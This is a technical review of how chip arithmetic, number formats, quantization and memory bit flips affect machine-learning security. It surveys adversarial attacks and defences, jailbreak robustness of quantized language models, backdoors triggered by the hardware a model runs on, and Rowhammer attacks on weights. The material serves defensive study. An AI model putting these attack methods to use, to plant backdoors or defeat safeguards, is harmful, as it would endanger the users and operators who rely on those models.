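# Chip and number-format properties as machine learning defences, and what they imply for language model safety

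## Number formats, hardware errors and attackers

A machine learning model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. In an image classifier, the input is a picture and the output is a label. In a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In theory these calculations use exact numbers, but a chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds what does not fit. Results that are too large become a special value for infinity, memory cells occasionally fail, and two chips running the same model on the same input often produce results that differ in the last digits.

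Since 2017 researchers have tried to use these imperfections to defend against inputs that fool a classifier, model theft and, in 2026, requests for harmful content. Attackers have also used them against models. The imperfections all belong to the platform, which consists of the chip that runs the model, its memory, the number format and the software that schedules the arithmetic. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications and additions at once. NVIDIA's A100 and its successor, the H100, are common examples.

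### How a chip stores a number

A number format is the scheme that stores a number in a fixed count of bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two and split the bits into three fields. One bit gives the sign. The exponent gives a power of two, which sets how large or small a number the format can reach. The mantissa gives the digits, which set how close together neighbouring values lie. The value is

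(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the bias is a constant that lets the exponent field, which holds only whole numbers from zero up, stand for negative powers as well. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter of the company's programming guide, works through the value −192, which equals −1 × 1.5 × 2⁷. In the 32-bit format FP32 the bias is 127, so the sign bit is 1, the exponent field holds 7 + 127 = 134, and the mantissa holds the .5 (the leading 1 is implicit and takes no space). A fraction such as 2/3 has an endless binary expansion, and the chip has to round it to a value that the format contains.

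Integer formats such as INT8 and INT4 have no exponent. They store evenly spaced whole numbers, which are multiplied by a separate scale factor shared by many weights.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next value | What a too-large result becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | infinity |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | infinity |
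| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | infinity |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | infinity or 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.125 | "not a number" or 448 |
| INT8 | whole numbers | 127 | 1 (before scaling) | 127 |
| INT4 | whole numbers | 7 | 1 (before scaling) | 7 |

FP16 and BF16 divide their sixteen bits differently. FP16 has three more mantissa bits, which makes its steps eight times finer, but its largest value is 65,504. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32 and almost the same range, but much coarser steps. Neither 16-bit format represents small differences well. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) stored 1.00012 in all three formats. The stored value was 1.00012004 in FP32 and 1 in both 16-bit formats. The two 8-bit floating-point formats are even coarser. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) defined them in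 *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* and recommended E4M3 (four exponent bits, three mantissa bits) for weights and E5M2 for the gradients used in training.

A model's weights can be stored in one number format and computed with in another. Micikevicius and colleagues expected chips to multiply FP8 inputs and produce the results in a wider format. Many current chips, including NVIDIA's generations before Blackwell and the GPUs in Apple's M5, have fast units for INT8 but none for 4-bit floating point. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) describes the usual workaround, in which software expands 4-bit weights to 16-bit floats during the multiplication. A "4-bit model" may therefore do all its arithmetic in FP16 or BF16, so a defence that relies on the limits of a format has to account for the format used in the arithmetic.

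### Rounding a weight to eight bits

Quantization converts weights, or activations (the intermediate values that a model computes between input and output), to a format with fewer bits. It saves memory and often time. In the version that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, set out, a group of weights shares one scale factor s:

s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 127

q = w / s, rounded to the nearest whole number between −127 and 127

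The chip stores q, and the model computes with q × s in place of the original weight w.

If the largest weight in a group is 0.635, the step s is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 is then 0.1234 / 0.005 = 24.68 steps, which rounds to 25, so the model uses 25 × 0.005 = 0.125. The error is 0.0016, and the maximum for this group is half a step, or 0.0025. INT4 replaces 127 with 7, which increases the step to about 0.0907. The same weight now rounds to one step, 0.0907, and the error is about twenty times as large.

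A single outlier can make a whole group less precise. If the largest weight were 12.7, the INT8 step would be 0.1 and every weight smaller than 0.05 would become zero. Engineers limit the damage by using smaller groups, with one scale per row of a weight table instead of one for the whole table, or one for every 16 or 32 values in the newer block formats. They can also choose an uneven grid. The 4-bit floating-point format FP4 has the positive values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) explains that this spacing is denser near zero and handles a wide spread of sizes better than the even grid of INT4.

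How much accuracy a language model loses when quantized depends mainly on the number of bits. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of quantization methods on several models. With 8-bit weights and activations, most methods kept accuracy within 1% of the BF16 original. With four bits for both, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept between 87.25% and 96.79% of its accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, depending on the method. Eight-bit conversion therefore loses little enough accuracy to be routine, so anything a developer hides in the exact values of the weights, for defence or attack, has to still work after it.

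### Why the order of addition matters

When a chip rounds after every step, (a + b) + c no longer always equals a + (b + c). Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Just above 1, BF16 values are 0.0078 apart, so adding less than half that gap (0.0039) to 1 leaves the total at 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

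A GPU divides long sums among many processing units and then combines the partial results, and the grouping varies from chip to chip. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. Its squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries, 10,000 × 0.0001, which is exactly 1. An A100 returned 0.9999999403953552 and an H100 returned 0.9999990463256836. Both chips work correctly, but the software library picks a different kernel (the small program that performs one operation) for each, and the two kernels group the additions differently.

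Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, add a second cause. NVIDIA's tensor cores, which multiply matrices, follow undocumented internal rounding rules that change between generations. The team ran seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three chips with NVIDIA's library, but all seven did with kernels that fix the order of addition and avoid the tensor cores. Rounding differences between chips therefore depend partly on the choice of software, and an operator can remove them from these operations.

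These differences can change the text a language model writes. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in twelve configurations (two GPU types, two or four GPUs, three batch sizes) and always took the most probable next token, which should give the same output every time. In one example, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only thirty problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

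The same GPU can give different answers to the same prompt at busy and quiet times. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls this effect the most common source of numerical noise. This variation complicates any scheme that tries to recognise a chip by its rounding.

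### Overflow

Overflow happens when a result is too large for its number format. The largest finite value in FP16 is 65,504, so a chip computing 300 × 300 in that format returns infinity (Inf) instead of 90,000. BF16 can represent larger numbers and stores the product as 90,112, the nearest value it has.

Adding a finite number to infinity (Inf) gives Inf. Subtracting Inf from Inf, or multiplying Inf by zero, has no meaningful answer and gives "not a number" (NaN). Any arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN, so one bad value spreads. The last step of a language model turns a score for every token into a probability, and standard software first subtracts the largest score from all the scores. If the largest score is Inf, subtracting it from itself gives NaN. Each probability is a fraction of a total that now contains this NaN, so all the probabilities become NaN at once.

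An ordinary processor (CPU) can raise a signal when a calculation overflows, and a program can catch it. Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024) point out in *Testing GPU Numerics* that NVIDIA GPUs have no such mechanism. NVIDIA confirms in a white paper that its GPUs have no status flag for overflow and no support for trap handlers, the routines that would interrupt a program at that moment. The calculation instead runs to the end and produces NaNs. The surrounding software then determines whether the user sees an error message, an empty reply or nonsense.

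Overflow does not always produce Inf. Micikevicius and colleagues gave E4M3 no code for infinity because the freed codes raised its largest value from 240 to 448. They recommended saturation, which replaces a result that is too large with the largest value. In an example from *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026), an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under the convention AMD follows and NaN under the one Google's JAX software follows. The industry specification allows both. The same model with the same weights could therefore continue with a wrong number on one platform and fail on another.

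### What a defender can do with a platform property

A defender can use chip and number-format properties to interfere with an attack, halt a computation, or identify and restrict where a model runs. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at another.

Disturbance comes mostly from rounding. An adversarial example is an input with small, carefully computed changes that make a model misclassify it, and rounding may remove those changes. With the INT8 step of 0.005 from the earlier example, a change from 0.1234 to 0.1244 disappears, because both values round to 0.125. But a change from 0.1224 to 0.1234 grows to 0.005, because the first value rounds to 0.120 and the second to 0.125. Rounding can therefore help or hinder an attacker. A defence of this kind may also only appear to work because of gradient masking, which means that it hides the gradients, the slopes that show an attacker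 which changes to make, without removing the weakness.

Halting relies on the model overflowing on harmful requests and no others. When a harmful request pushes a value inside the model past 65,504, the output turns into NaN and the user gets no usable answer. This works only if the sums actually run in FP16 or a similarly narrow format, and the platform doesn't clamp overflowing values to the format's maximum.

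To identify a platform, a defender needs a measurable property that differs between platforms, such as rounding, speed or the list of supported formats. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker or auditor may be able to infer a service's hardware, batch size or load by repeating queries and comparing the outputs. A developer can also try to build a model that works only on approved chips. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, compared ten AI chips and found that only two, the A100 and AMD's AIE, supported INT4, a difference that a lock could use. Such a lock is a measure against copying and does not restrict what a user of an approved chip asks the model to do.

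### Who the attackers are

The least powerful attacker is a user with black-box access, who can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see the weights or the platform. This attacker typically tries to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The user can try thousands of prompts but cannot change the chip or the number format.

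Someone who holds the weights has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model. They can compute gradients, retrain the model or remove parts of it, and they also choose the platform. A value that overflows in FP16 fits easily in BF16, and switching formats often means changing one setting. Whether or not the attacker holds the weights, an attack may be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. A defence tested only against older attacks that weren't adapted to it has not had a hard test.

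Möller and colleagues assume an attacker who alters a model before the customer receives it. The attacker may be the model's provider, someone who tampers with the model in transit, or someone who uploads an altered copy to a public site such as Hugging Face. The customer may test the model on small development machines and then run it on larger ones. The attacker plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, and that condition can be which chip the model runs on.

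Finally, an attacker may share or control the machine. On a rented server, another customer might try to flip bits in the memory that holds the model. An operator or intruder with full rights can copy the weights or switch off a check for NaN. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the approved hardware from their threat model. For that problem, they point to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip meant to keep out even the machine's operator.

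Which of these people a defender faces depends on how the model reaches its users.

| Attacker | A provider serves the model | The weights are published |
|---|---|---|
| User who only sends prompts | Always present | Present wherever someone builds a service on the weights |
| Holder of the weights | Only after a theft or leak, or inside the company | Anyone who downloads them |
| Supplier who alters the model | Present if the provider takes in outside models or converted copies | Present for everyone who downloads, above all from third parties |
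| Someone who shares or controls the machine | Other customers, data-centre staff, intruders | The downloader controls the machine; co-tenants remain a threat on rented servers |

A provider that serves a model chooses the chip, the number format and the software, and can keep all three fixed. A developer who publishes weights leaves that choice to everyone who downloads them, including the people the defence is supposed to stop. Models on phones, in cars or in medical devices fall in between, because the developer selects the hardware but the weights are stored on the user's device, and the user may manage to extract them. Clifford and colleagues designed their locks for that situation, in which the attacker has the model but lacks the approved chip.

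## Low precision as a defence, from 2017

Coarse arithmetic seemed like it could protect an image classifier because rounding erases small differences, and an adversarial example often differs from the original picture by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness. Reducing the number of colour levels in a picture before classifying it was already a known defence in 2017. A quantized network rounds at every layer, so it seemed plausible that it would offer more of the same protection while also saving memory and power.

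Most of the experiments that tested this idea used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

attacked picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, the gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many small steps of this kind and, after each one, pulls any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that the model still labels correctly. On the ten-class datasets used below, guessing gives about 10%.

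### Networks with two weight values

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) tested the extreme case of low precision, networks in which every hidden-layer weight and activation is either +1 or −1. They had two reasons to expect robustness. First, a leading explanation attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of ordinary networks, which lets thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output, and binarized networks respond more abruptly. Second, binarized networks are hard to train, and they might also be hard to attack because attackers use the same gradients as trainers.

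On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the largest binarized network kept 78% accuracy when FGSM could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, while its full-precision counterpart kept 17%. But the largest binarized network trained with an added learned factor that shrinks the activations kept only 16% under the same attack.

Galloway and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because plain binarized networks mask gradients in two ways. First, multiplying by ±1 instead of the usual small weights makes the final scores larger, by about four times in their smallest network. This pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. Second, a binarized network's output is jagged, so its slopes point in unhelpful directions. They considered this second kind of masking harder to overcome.

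Their black-box test supports the suspicion. They trained a small substitute model on 150 images, computed adversarial examples on it and tested the original networks on those examples. The largest full-precision network kept 73% accuracy, compared with 17% in the white-box test, where the attacker had its gradients. The plain binarized network kept 39%, half its white-box accuracy. An attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who knows almost nothing, so the white-box attack on the binarized network had clearly failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

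Galloway and colleagues also tested networks in which one layer's binary weights were drawn at random each time the network ran, so each step of an attack ran against a different network. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, the best of these random networks kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps, while nearly all the full-precision networks had fallen to zero. After 1,000 steps the random network was down to 38%. The attack made no allowance for the randomness, although there was already a standard way to do so, by averaging the gradient over several random draws. Galloway and colleagues nevertheless counted robustness as a benefit of binarization. Other researchers later proposed binarization for a separate purpose, protection against flipped bits in memory.

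### How rounding can enlarge a perturbation

Two years later, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) reported in *Defensive Quantization* that ordinary quantization makes a classifier easier to fool. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and quantized its activations to between one and five bits. At five bits, accuracy on clean pictures barely fell, from 94.8% at full precision to 94.7%. Accuracy under an FGSM attack with ε = 8 fell much further, from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% at five bits and 8.5% at two bits.

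To find out why, they compared the activations for a clean picture (A) with those for its attacked version (A′), before and after rounding to three bits:

relative distance = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Measured after the first layer, rounding reduced this distance only when ε was small. Above an ε of about 3, rounding increased it. As in the earlier INT8 example, rounding can erase a change or enlarge it, and larger changes cross into a new rounding interval more often. A perturbation also grows as it passes from layer to layer. A change that is tiny in the picture can therefore be large by the time it reaches the deeper layers, where rounding makes it larger still.

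Their remedy was to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, and the constant for the whole network is at most the product of those of its layers. If each of 28 layers stretched a difference by 1.2, for example, the total could reach 1.2²⁸, or about 165. If no layer stretches anything, the perturbation can't grow. Lin and colleagues encouraged this during training by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

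total loss = classification loss + (β/2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the weight matrices W of all layers, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W leaves every vector's length unchanged, and that layer's penalty is zero. They called the combination of penalty and rounding Defensive Quantization.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
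|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean pictures | 94.8 | 42.0 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Ordinary training, FGSM | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| β = 0.0003, FGSM | 41.8 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| β = 0.0006, FGSM | 45.7 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| β = 0.001, FGSM | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the penalty. At β = 0.001, the full-precision network rose from 39.3% to 49.1%. The best quantized network reached 51.8%, so rounding added at most 2.7 points to the 9.8 from the penalty. At the lowest β, only one-bit rounding still gave an advantage.

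The table also covers only FGSM. Against PGD at the same ε, the network with Defensive Quantization kept 4% accuracy and the ordinary one 1%. The method helped more when combined with adversarial training (training the model on attacked pictures), raising accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%, or from 43% to 50% with a variant of the training that needs less computation. But these runs added the penalty and the rounding together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the number format.

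### Gradient masking

A rounding function is shaped like a staircase, with zero slope on each step and an undefined slope at the jumps, so an attacker who computes the exact gradient of a quantized network learns nothing from it. Attackers usually get around this with the straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it as a straight line when computing the gradient. People who train quantized networks need the estimator for the same reason. Lin and colleagues used it in their experiments, which makes the weakness they found more credible.

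Even with this fix, a quantized network can mask its gradients elsewhere. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) tested binarized networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD with ε = 8 and 20 random restarts. Full-precision versions of VGG-16 and another common architecture fell to 0% accuracy, but VGG-16 kept 59.26% with binary weights and activations, and 38.49% with binary weights only. Neither binarized version was adversarially trained.

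The cause lay in the last step of the network, where the softmax function turns the scores a for all the labels into probabilities p. The gradient that the attacker needs is the product of two parts:

gradient = (p − y) × J

Here y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and J records how each score changes with each pixel. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, p is nearly equal to y and the first part is nearly zero. Suppose a two-label classifier gives scores of 120 and 0. The probability of the second label is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which is too small for FP32 and becomes exactly zero. The gradient is then zero as well, and the attack has no direction to follow, although a small change to the picture might still flip the label. (A language model that overflows is a more extreme case, because NaN has no slope at all.)

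Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied all the scores by a single positive number β before the softmax:

p(β) = softmax(β × a)

gradient = (p(β) − y) × βJ

The largest score remains the largest, so the network's predicted label for each picture doesn't change. With β = 0.01, the scores in the example become 1.2 and 0, the probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23, and the gradient returns. But if β is too small, the second part of the product shrinks towards zero. They therefore tried two ways of choosing β. One sets β so that J neither stretches nor shrinks signals on average, while keeping the top probability at least 0.01 below 1. The other searches for the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the picture.

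With either choice, PGD reduced the accuracy of all five networks with binary weights to 0.00% on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, which had kept 78% accuracy in a single run of ordinary PGD, fell to 0.02% or less. The rescaling barely affected adversarially trained networks. The full-precision one went from 48.73% to 47.17%, and three binarized ones ended somewhat lower, at between 39% and 42%.

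Several signs of gradient masking were visible before anyone repaired the gradients. Giving PGD more steps did not improve it on the binarized networks, and adversarial examples computed on a full-precision network fooled them more often than examples computed with their own gradients. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0.41%, while a single run of PGD had reduced it only to 26.98%. However, PGD did improve when Gupta and Ajanthan allowed larger changes to the pixels, as it would on a network without masking, so passing this common check alone does not rule masking out.

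Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier defence by Rakin and others, which passed activations through the S-shaped tanh function and then rounded them to two bits. In their reproduction, with adversarial training throughout, this network was 71.03% accurate against a white-box attack but only 61.57% accurate against a black-box one. The full-precision network was less accurate against the white-box attack, as is normal, at 50.51% compared with 65.58%. When Lin and colleagues replaced tanh with a simpler function but kept the two bits, white-box accuracy again fell below black-box accuracy and the robustness advantage disappeared.

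### Weights or activations

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, separated the effect of rounding weights from that of rounding activations. They trained networks at one to four bits on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked each network in five ways. Rounding only the weights had no visible effect on robustness. Under a many-step version of FGSM, networks with only their weights rounded kept 6% to 8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 7% for the full-precision network.

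The network with binary weights and activations kept 66% under the same attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack, computed with the straight-through estimator, reduced it to 11%, and an attack that estimates gradients from random samples reduced it to 16%. A third attack, called ZOO, estimates the slope of the output g by nudging one pixel at a time by a small amount h in both directions:

slope ≈ (g(x + h) − g(x − h)) / 2h

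ZOO estimates the slope by nudging the input in two directions and comparing the outputs. This works well on a smooth network, and it reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 0%. When activations are rounded, both nudges often end in the same rounding interval and the estimated slope is zero, or one of them crosses into the next interval and the estimate is far too large. The fully quantized networks kept between 56% and 83% accuracy under ZOO. An attack that doesn't use the network's gradients can therefore also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

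These results seem to conflict with those of Gupta and Ajanthan, who found masking in networks where only the weights were binary. The difference is probably due to how the two studies treated the first and last layers. Bernhard and colleagues left both in full precision, and the final scores of their weight-only networks varied about as much as those of the original network. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer of the networks that showed masking. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they followed the usual practice of keeping the first and last layers in floating point and adding scaling factors between layers. Those networks showed no masking, and ordinary FGSM and PGD fooled them completely.

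### Adaptive attacks as the test of a defence

Bernhard and colleagues also noticed that an adversarial picture that fooled the full-precision network often failed on a quantized copy, and that a picture made for one bit width often failed on another. Rounding can erase the attack, and the gradients of the different versions point in different directions. They suggested combining several precisions into one defence and reported promising results.

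A defence called EMPIR did this with three models that voted on the label. One ran at full precision, one had 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one had two bits for both. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked it in the simplest way they could think of. They averaged the three models' probabilities for each label and ran PGD on the average:

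average probability = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3

After 100 attack steps, EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.5% at an ε of 0.031 on a 0–1 scale, or about 8/255. Its developers had reported 13.5% at an ε more than three times as large. The attack worked even though it targeted the average of the three models, which isn't ideal because an attacker needs to fool only two of them.

EMPIR was one of thirteen defences in the study, all from leading machine learning conferences, and the team substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. By 2020 nearly all published defences had been tested against attacks designed for them, up from almost none in 2017, but most of these tests were too weak. Some developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, or stopped the attack while it was still improving. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't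 be automated and that someone has to work out, for each defence, which part makes it resist attacks and how to get past it.

Two general tools help with defences based on a platform's arithmetic. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation replaces a step that has no usable slope with a similar smooth function when computing gradients, and the straight-through estimator is one example. Expectation over Transformation deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws:

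gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ (gradient with random draw rᵢ)

The attacker then looks for a change that works on average across random versions, instead of following the slope of one. An attacker could use either tool on chips with approximate multipliers, which are circuits that save power by computing slightly wrong products.

Tramèr and colleagues add another warning sign to those above. An adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one is probably badly designed. They accept that some version of the underlying ideas may improve robustness, but they say the defender must show this.

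### Switching precision at random

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) reported that attacks transfer poorly between precisions in adversarially trained networks too, and proposed changing the precision at random during both training and use. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, combined this idea with a chip design that can switch quickly between bit widths.

During training, their method picks a precision between 4 and 16 bits for each batch of pictures, computes adversarial examples at that precision and updates the network on them. The network stores a separate average and spread of the activations for each precision, which makes the versions differ more. In use, the system picks a precision at random for each input, so a picture that an attacker prepared for 6 bits may be processed at 11.

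| PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy (%) | Full precision | Random precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17 | 65.15 | 13.98 |
| PGD on the average of all precisions | 51.17 | 60.14 | 8.97 |
| AutoAttack | 47.18 | 54.56 | 7.38 |
| Bandits (uses no gradients) | 59.75 | 71.75 | 12.00 |

Both networks had adversarial training, and their accuracy on clean pictures was nearly the same (82.02% and 82.16%). The second row shows the team's own adaptive test, which uses the same averaging that broke EMPIR. The test removed about a third of the gain and left 9 points. This is much better than EMPIR's result, partly because the underlying network already had real robustness from its training.

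The remaining gain is less certain than it looks. AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 54.56%. It did more damage than the adaptive attack designed for the defence, even though it did not target all the precisions at once. By the reasoning of Tramèr and colleagues, this suggests that the adaptive attack was not the strongest available. An obvious next step would be to run AutoAttack on the average of all precisions, but Fu and colleagues reported results only for AutoAttack and the averaged attack separately. In their main tests, they also assumed that the attacker picks a precision at random, as the defender does. They reasoned that an attacker might choose the more damaging precisions, but that the defender could equally favour the more robust ones.

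Random switching has a further weakness when an attacker can try again. If the system chooses among all 13 widths from 4 to 16 bits with equal chance, a picture that works at only one width will succeed once in 13 attempts on average. That may be acceptable for a camera that photographs a car once, but random switching gives much less protection to an online service that accepts the same input repeatedly.

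*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to speech recognition and to number formats that ordinary GPUs support. The system randomly chooses FP32, FP16 or BF16 for each recording and needs no retraining. It can also run a recording in all three formats and compare the transcripts. These should be nearly the same for an unaltered recording but often differ for an attacked one, so the system flags a recording when the average difference in words is large.

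For most of the models, changing the number format had almost no effect on accuracy on clean speech. One Transformer model got 2.15% of words wrong both in FP32 and with random formats. One exception was a model of an older design, trained in FP16, which got 2.92% of words wrong in FP16, 5.75% in BF16 and 3.84% with random formats.

Pizarro and colleagues built an adaptive attack that adds up the loss over all three formats and searches for a single change to the recording that fools them all. In response, they combined precision switching with an existing detector that measures how uncertain the model is about each piece of text. To get past both, an attacker has to add much louder noise, which a person can hear. This may not be much of an obstacle if a voice assistant is acting alone in an empty room.

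### Quantized models in 2025 and 2026

Eight-bit networks are now standard on small devices such as doorbells and industrial sensors, and several studies had found them at least as robust as full-precision networks. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that much of this apparent robustness came from attacks poorly suited to quantized networks. Their attacker sends 50,000 pictures to a device and sees only the labels it returns. The attacker then trains a full-precision copy on those labels and computes adversarial examples on the copy, where the gradients are smooth.

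Although the copy agreed with the device on only 82–84% of pictures, the attack reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit network on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0%, a loss of 47.3 points. The best competing attack, which also used the network's confidence in each label, reduced accuracy by 19.7 points. Collecting the answers would take a little under half an hour at the 30 pictures per second that the test boards' camera could deliver, and the attacker has to do it only once. On full-precision networks, the same method did worse than existing attacks, so which kind of network appears more robust depends on the attack a researcher chooses.

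Three differences may explain why this attack succeeded when Bernhard and colleagues and Fu and colleagues found poor transfer. Huckelberry and colleagues attacked 8-bit networks, where rounding changes much less than at one or two bits. They trained the copy on the device's own outputs, and the networks they attacked had no adversarial training, unlike those of Fu and colleagues. Poor transfer is therefore a weak basis for a defence if the attacker can query the target first.

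For language models the evidence is more mixed. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared code-writing models with their quantized versions and found that the quantized ones sometimes coped better with altered prompts and with noise added to the weights. In one case, changing "python" to "Python" and adding the word "the" made the original models write wrong code, but the quantized versions still wrote correct code. The proposed explanation is that rounding acts like noise during training and pushes a model to rely on more robust patterns. This resembles the early argument for binarized classifiers and faces the same objection. An edit that causes errors in the original but not in the quantized copy may only show that the two have different weak points. Settling the question would require searching for harmful edits directly on the quantized model.

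Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, take the opposite view of language models on phones and local servers. They call the apparent protection from missing gradients an illusion, because attackers can get past it with averaged gradients, black-box searches or a full-precision copy. They also expect rounding errors to build up over dozens of layers and help a jailbreak that the 16-bit model would have resisted. They rely on earlier work for this mechanism, which is the same amplification that Lin and colleagues measured in image classifiers. A published model is easier still to attack, because anyone can download the full-precision weights instead of training a copy.

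## Flipped bits in memory, from 2019

A bit flip changes the model itself, unlike the attacks in the previous section, which change its input. A running model keeps its weights in memory, and when a stored 0 becomes a 1, the altered model produces every later answer until someone reloads it. Cosmic rays and electrical interference flip bits by accident, and attackers can flip them on purpose. The number format determines how much one flipped bit can change a weight, so researchers have proposed several formats as protection.

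### Rowhammer

Computers and GPUs keep their working data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and their charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading a row also slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program reads the same row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write, such as another customer's model on a shared machine.

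Bits tend to flip more easily in newer memory. The number of accesses needed for a flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4. Manufacturers added a countermeasure that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but attackers found ways around it.

For about ten years, researchers demonstrated Rowhammer only on the memory attached to ordinary processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first bit flips in the memory of a separate GPU, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card. They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip could lower the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. They saw no flips on an A100 or on a consumer card, the RTX 3080, and they had error correction switched off.

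### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A weight of 0.01 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. In BF16, where the bias is 127, its exponent field holds 120, or 01111000 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, the field holds 248, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2¹²¹, or about 3.4 × 10³⁶. FP16 has a five-bit exponent field and a bias of 15, so the field holds 8, or 01000. Flipping the first bit changes it to 24, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2⁹, or about 655. Flipping the last mantissa bit of the original FP16 weight changes the weight by less than 0.00001.

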